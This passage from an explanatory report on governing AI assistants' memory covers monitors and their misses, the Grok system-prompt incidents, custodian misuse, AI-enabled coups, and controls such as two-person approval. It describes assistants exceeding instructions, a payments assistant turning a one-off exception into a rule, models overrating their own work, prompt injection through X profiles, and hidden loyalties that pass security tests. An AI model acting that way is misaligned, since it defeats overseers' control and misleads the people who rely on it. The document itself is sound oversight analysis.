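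### Reviewing the riskiest entries first

The calculation supports the reply that custodians don't have to read everything. With the invented figures, a custodian who reads the flagged entries is nine times as likely to catch a harmful permission change as one who reads the random sample, and spends less time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which people approve individual decisions that are above a certain value or involve vulnerable people, and otherwise watch for exceptions or review overall results.

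This works only as well as the software that sorts the entries. The software can easily flag "Invoices from this supplier need no second approval", but it may miss "This supplier is fully verified", which might have the same effect on a payment without mentioning approval. It may also miss a wrong bank account number, which changes no permission but could send money to a stranger. The company should therefore also keep a small random sample of unflagged entries, mainly to find what the software misses.

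Setting priorities also requires deciding some cases in advance, which people seem reluctant to do. A second group in Yan's study set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach. Overall, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. Participants nevertheless felt about equally in control under either system. These results call for some caution because Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group with rules, and each person in that group saw only the requests that their own rules produced.

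A policy of "ask the custodian about anything risky" could fail in the same way. An approval rule built into the banking software would avoid this, because nobody would have to spot the danger in the supplier note at the end of a long list. Experienced developers already do some of their oversight beforehand. The 17 interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits for their agents and planned work with them, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results.

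### What automated monitors miss

Software can check every entry without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from and compares the effect of an action with the user's instructions. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. The agents used small models, and the monitor needed complete records of what they had done. When some records were missing, the rule of blocking anything uncertain reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 per cent.

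Automated approval also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's figures from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

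*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the design, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. The payments assistant made the same mistake when it turned one exception into a rule. A monitor for its memory might also mistake the manager's message for approval and let the note through.

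Under that design, changes to files inside a project's folder also skip the classifier, because people can inspect them later through version control. This makes sense for code, but if an assistant keeps its memory in such a file, the classifier would not check new entries before they take effect.

A model may also overestimate the quality of its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate whether a coding agent using the same model had completed its task. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73 per cent of the time on average, but the agent succeeded on only 35 per cent of the 100 tasks. Telling models to look for bugs instead of confirming that the code was correct reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. A memory monitor should likewise look for reasons why an entry might be wrong. Using a different model from the assistant's might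 also help, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Who answers for a monitor's mistake

If a monitor approves the supplier note and the assistant pays the month-five invoice, someone still has to explain the payment to the finance director. The monitor's developer can reasonably answer for whether it works as described. But Anthropic warns that its classifier does not eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so in practice the customer has to decide which changes are high-stakes. European law also makes the deployer responsible for assigning overseers to high-risk systems, regardless of how much of the reading is done by software.

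The custodian can answer for the entries they approved and the alerts they dismissed, but it would be unfair to blame them for an entry that the monitor never showed them. Whoever decided that the monitor was good enough, perhaps the finance director, should answer for the entries it was likely to miss. That person can do so only if they knew the monitor's error rate when deciding, so the company should first test the monitor on memories from its own assistant and record the result.

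In OpenAI's system, the user can resume a session after a false alarm. If most alerts are false alarms, users could start to dismiss them as habitually as Claude Code's users approve requests. The company should log who dismissed each alert and why, and have the internal auditor check some of those decisions.

The company should also record the custodian's workload. If it allows 50 minutes a day for 1,000 entries, it has decided that about 900 will go unread, and it should say so before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the custodian may be blamed for the company's decision.

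## Grok's system prompt and the risk of concentrated control

Custodians will miss bad entries if they have too little time, but they can also write bad entries themselves if they have too much power, either dishonestly or with good intentions that colleagues would not have shared. The clearest public examples of such changes involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own website and on the social network X. Twice in 2025, xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to someone changing its system prompt without proper approval.

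A system prompt is text that a company puts before every conversation to tell a model what it is and how to behave. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* calls it hidden text because users don't normally see it. It is persistent context, but not memory learned from use. People at xAI write Grok's prompt, which can shape the answers a great many users get, whereas the payments assistant wrote the supplier note itself. The Grok incidents therefore show what can happen when people can edit an assistant's context, not how assistants form false memories. They may also make errors look easier to find than they usually are, since anyone on X could see Grok's strange replies.

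### The changes of February and May 2025

By 23 February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users had found a new line in its search instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the discovery to screenshots from an X user who writes about AI and law.

Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so the employee was not the only person at fault.

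Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system was working, because xAI let users see the prompt. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin described that instruction as a precaution against the prompt accidentally appearing in replies.

The second incident was more conspicuous. On 14 May, Grok started answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

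More than a day after reporters started asking questions, xAI published a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted. The company said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI did not name anyone or explain how they got past the review, but it implied that an employee was responsible by promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. One of Grok's replies to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special access to information about who edited its prompt.

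### Whether xAI's remedies worked

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent unreviewed changes, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only xAI and Anthropic published any system prompts for their main systems. But xAI's published history was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that xAI had blamed offensive posts in July 2025 on a prompt line that did not appear anywhere in that history. He recommended that xAI update the GitHub record automatically whenever it changed a prompt, because its manual process was plainly inadequate. 404 Media reported that the prompts for some of Grok's personas, including a "crazy conspiracist", became public only because Grok's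 website exposed them.

In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. This conflicts with the November comparison. Either xAI had stopped keeping its record current by then, or Willison did not think an incomplete record counted.

The July posts also tested the other two promises. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied Grok on X and brought back instructions the company had abandoned. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A review of prompt edits would not necessarily cover changes to other code that inserts text into the prompt. Sixteen hours is a long time for a company that had promised constant monitoring two months earlier.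 It isn't clear whether the monitoring team failed to notice the posts or lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

Publishing the prompt worked better later that month. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for Musk's or xAI's. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and should align itself with the company (quoted in Fortune, 2025). xAI changed the prompt and published the new version, so Willison (2025) could point to the exact line that now required "independent analysis". But if xAI is right that the behaviour came from the model's own reasoning, reading the earlier prompt might not have revealed the problem.

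None of the three remedies would have stopped an incident in August 2026 either. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes how users put accusations against Musk in their X profiles and asked Grok to repeat the profiles, which did not require editing the system prompt.

### Four ways to misuse a custodian's powers

A custodian of an assistant's memory could misuse the role in several ways, which need different kinds of access.

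| Misuse | Access it needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Steering answers | Permission to write instructions or memories | People who see many answers, or who compare the text with an earlier version |
| Reading private material | Permission to read | Almost nobody, unless the system logs who opens each entry |
| Deleting evidence | Permission to delete entries and their history | Someone who holds a separate copy |
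| Favouring one party in a shared assistant | Permission to write to memory that several people rely on | The people who lose out, if they can compare their treatment with that of others |

A person can steer an assistant without breaking any internal rule. According to Maginative, Musk posted on 12 July 2025 that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political answers through the system prompt. As the owner, he could presumably approve his own changes. The February instruction would have misled users just as much if a manager had approved it, so approval alone does not show that a change is fair to the people who rely on the assistant.

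Reading users' data leaves the fewest signs, because the assistant behaves exactly as before. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. The Russian-language report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) describes a request for which the model needed about 192 kilobytes, but the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes. The tool also uploaded a test password in the code without masking it. Turning off the setting for improving the model did not stop the uploads. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI misused the files, but users learned about the copying only because an outsider examined the network traffic. People who keep their assistant's memory on their own devices are less exposed to a curious administrator, but a tool can still upload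 more than it needs.

Musk responded by promising to delete all the uploaded data. Users had good reason to want that, but deletion could also destroy the best evidence of what the company had collected. The same conflict arose in May 2025, when someone deleted many of Grok's replies. Removing them from public view was reasonable, and screenshots preserved some of the evidence, but nobody is likely to take screenshots of a payments assistant's memory.

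Someone can show favouritism by adding memories that look harmless. Suppose the finance manager has a friend who works for one supplier, and she adds the memory "This supplier values prompt payment". The assistant starts to pay that supplier first. Every payment is valid, and the other suppliers know only that their money arrives later than it used to. They cannot complain of favouritism unless they know how the assistant treats their competitor.

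### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a far more extreme form of concentrated control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy. Coups have traditionally depended on many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, this check would disappear.

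They describe three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. The leaders of an AI project could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it passes its security tests and later acts for them, for example once it controls military robots. Senior people could also keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power. These dangers can reinforce each other, because a hidden loyalty is easier to conceal when fewer people can examine the system.

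Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Their argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace the people a coup would need. It is stronger if one project gets well ahead of the others, since rivals with similar systems could resist.

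The Grok incidents show much less than this. The February instruction was a readable sentence that users found and xAI removed, whereas a loyalty trained into a model's weights would leave no such sentence. Neither change gave anyone exclusive access to a powerful capability. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions come closest to a loyalty, but they were not hidden for long, and xAI says they were unintended. The incidents do show that a company's internal controls can fail even for a short text that anyone on the staff could read, which is a reason to doubt that informal controls would be enough for something much harder to inspect.

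xAI is not the only company whose leaders can override its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of executives.

### What each remedy would cost

Requiring two people to approve a change is the most direct form of separation of duties. A dishonest custodian would have to persuade or deceive a colleague, and an honest one would get a second opinion. The EU will require two people to confirm some biometric matches, but it will not require anything similar for memories. Grok's record suggests that how the rule is enforced matters a great deal. Reviewers missed the change in February, someone bypassed them in May, and in July the old instructions came in through other code.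 The software should therefore refuse any change to instructions or memory that lacks a second approval, whatever route it takes.

The second person's attention matters too. If two reviewers each recognise 80 per cent of harmful entries, and do so independently, the share that gets past both is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

At 14 per cent each, roughly the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the result is very different:

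0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, or 74 per cent

Real reviewers may do worse than this, because each may rely on the other to be careful. In the example with forty assistants, a second reviewer who checked flagged entries against the original conversations would also add more than three hours of work a day.

In an emergency, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, waiting for a second approval could prolong the harm. A sensible rule, much like Microsoft's for sponsors, would let one person suspend an assistant or tighten its limits, but require two people to restart it or loosen its limits. Suspending an assistant can also cause harm, for example if someone does it to block payments to a supplier they dislike, so a second person should review each suspension within a day.

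Records that the custodian cannot alter would help against deletion and secret edits, but they have to come directly from the system that the assistant uses. xAI's manually updated history omitted a line that the company later blamed for an incident, so even a perfect copy would have been incomplete. Unalterable records may also preserve private information that the custodian has rightly removed from the assistant's memory. One solution is to keep a permanent record of who changed an entry and when, and store the text separately, where only the auditor and a privacy officer acting together can erase it. Someone still has to maintain this second store and control access to it.

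An outside auditor is useful mainly when the people inside an organisation depend on the person they are checking. The auditor could compare the published instructions with the ones in use, or ask the assistant the same question about several people to see whether it favours one. Such checks are still rare. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers provided no third-party test results for 23 of 30 AI agents. Audits cost money, give another organisation access to private material, and usually happen long after a change. An auditor the custodian can hire and dismiss will also not be very independent.

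Publishing instructions lets many more people look for problems and takes the company little effort. This happened with Grok's instructions in July 2025, though readers can only check what the company publishes. Publication can also help people get around the rules. If the payments company announced that it checked only invoices above €5,000, a fraudster could send several for €4,900. Publication suits a public chatbot's general instructions, but memories about particular people should stay private. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a middle way. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the regulator a report on each model that includes the system prompt.

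Notifying users takes even less work if notices go only to the people a change affects. When xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads, it changed a setting on its servers and issued no official notice, so users did not learn from the company that they might need to replace exposed passwords. In the payments case, the assistant's software could notify both approvers whenever a new memory reduced the number of approvals. The approver who was ill in month two would then have seen the notice on returning to work, well before the month-five payment. People would ignore notices if they received too many, and some notices could reveal private information or warn a dishonest employee of an investigation. An investigator should therefore be able to delay a notice, up to a fixed time limit, if the auditor agrees.

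Rotation means giving the role to someone else after a set period. Some banks require employees to take holidays because a colleague who covers for them for two weeks may find a fraud that needs constant attention to conceal. A new custodian might likewise question an entry that the old one had stopped noticing. But they would know less about past decisions, and every handover increases the number of people who have seen private material. A yearly change, or a fortnight each year with the deputy in charge, would probably be enough for most companies. Rotation doesn't help if every custodian reports to the person who is misusing the assistant.

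People need a way to appeal against an entry, or against a custodian's refusal to correct one. A supplier who suspects unfair treatment could ask why its invoices take longer, and someone other than the custodian would check the assistant's memory. Appeals take time, and a supplier could use one to delay an unwelcome but accurate decision. Employees who object also need protection. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports one engineer's account of losing his job. The allegation is unproven, but fear of dismissal could keep people quiet even where an appeal procedure exists.

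### Proposing, approving and auditing a change

The payments company doesn't need every remedy for every memory. It could use the strictest controls for entries that affect money or access and lighter ones for everything else:

| Change | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred style for emails | The assistant | Nobody in advance, but the employee concerned can correct it | The internal auditor, through an occasional sample |
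| An exception to an approval rule | The supervisor of accounts payable | The finance director | The internal auditor, every time |
| A suspension or a stricter limit | The supervisor or her deputy | Nobody in advance, but the finance director reviews it within a day | The internal auditor, every month |
| Permanent deletion of an entry's history | The supervisor | The internal auditor and the privacy officer | An outside auditor, once a year |

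In month two, the finance manager would still ask for an exception for the urgent invoice, but neither she nor the assistant could save it. The supervisor would write "One approval is enough for this invoice only. This exception ends when the invoice is paid", and link this entry to the manager's message. The finance director would compare the entry with the message and approve the entry. The software would notify both approvers and send the internal auditor a copy of the change.

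If the finance director were travelling, the supplier might have to wait until evening. The company could name a deputy, such as the chief operating officer, so that urgent invoices don't depend on reaching one person. The deputy should not be the finance manager, because she would then be approving her own request.

By month five, the exception would have ended, so the assistant would ask for a second approval. If it tried to pay without one, the banking software should refuse the payment. The internal auditor could then find out whether someone had changed the entry, the assistant had ignored it, or another memory had replaced it.

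This arrangement needs at least three people who can disagree with one another, which a family business or a sole operator may not have. A very small company could ask its outside accountant to hold the records and review exceptions once a month. Even in a larger company, the supervisor and the finance director could agree to favour a supplier, or the chief executive could order both to do it. In either case, the internal auditor would have to take the records directly to the board.
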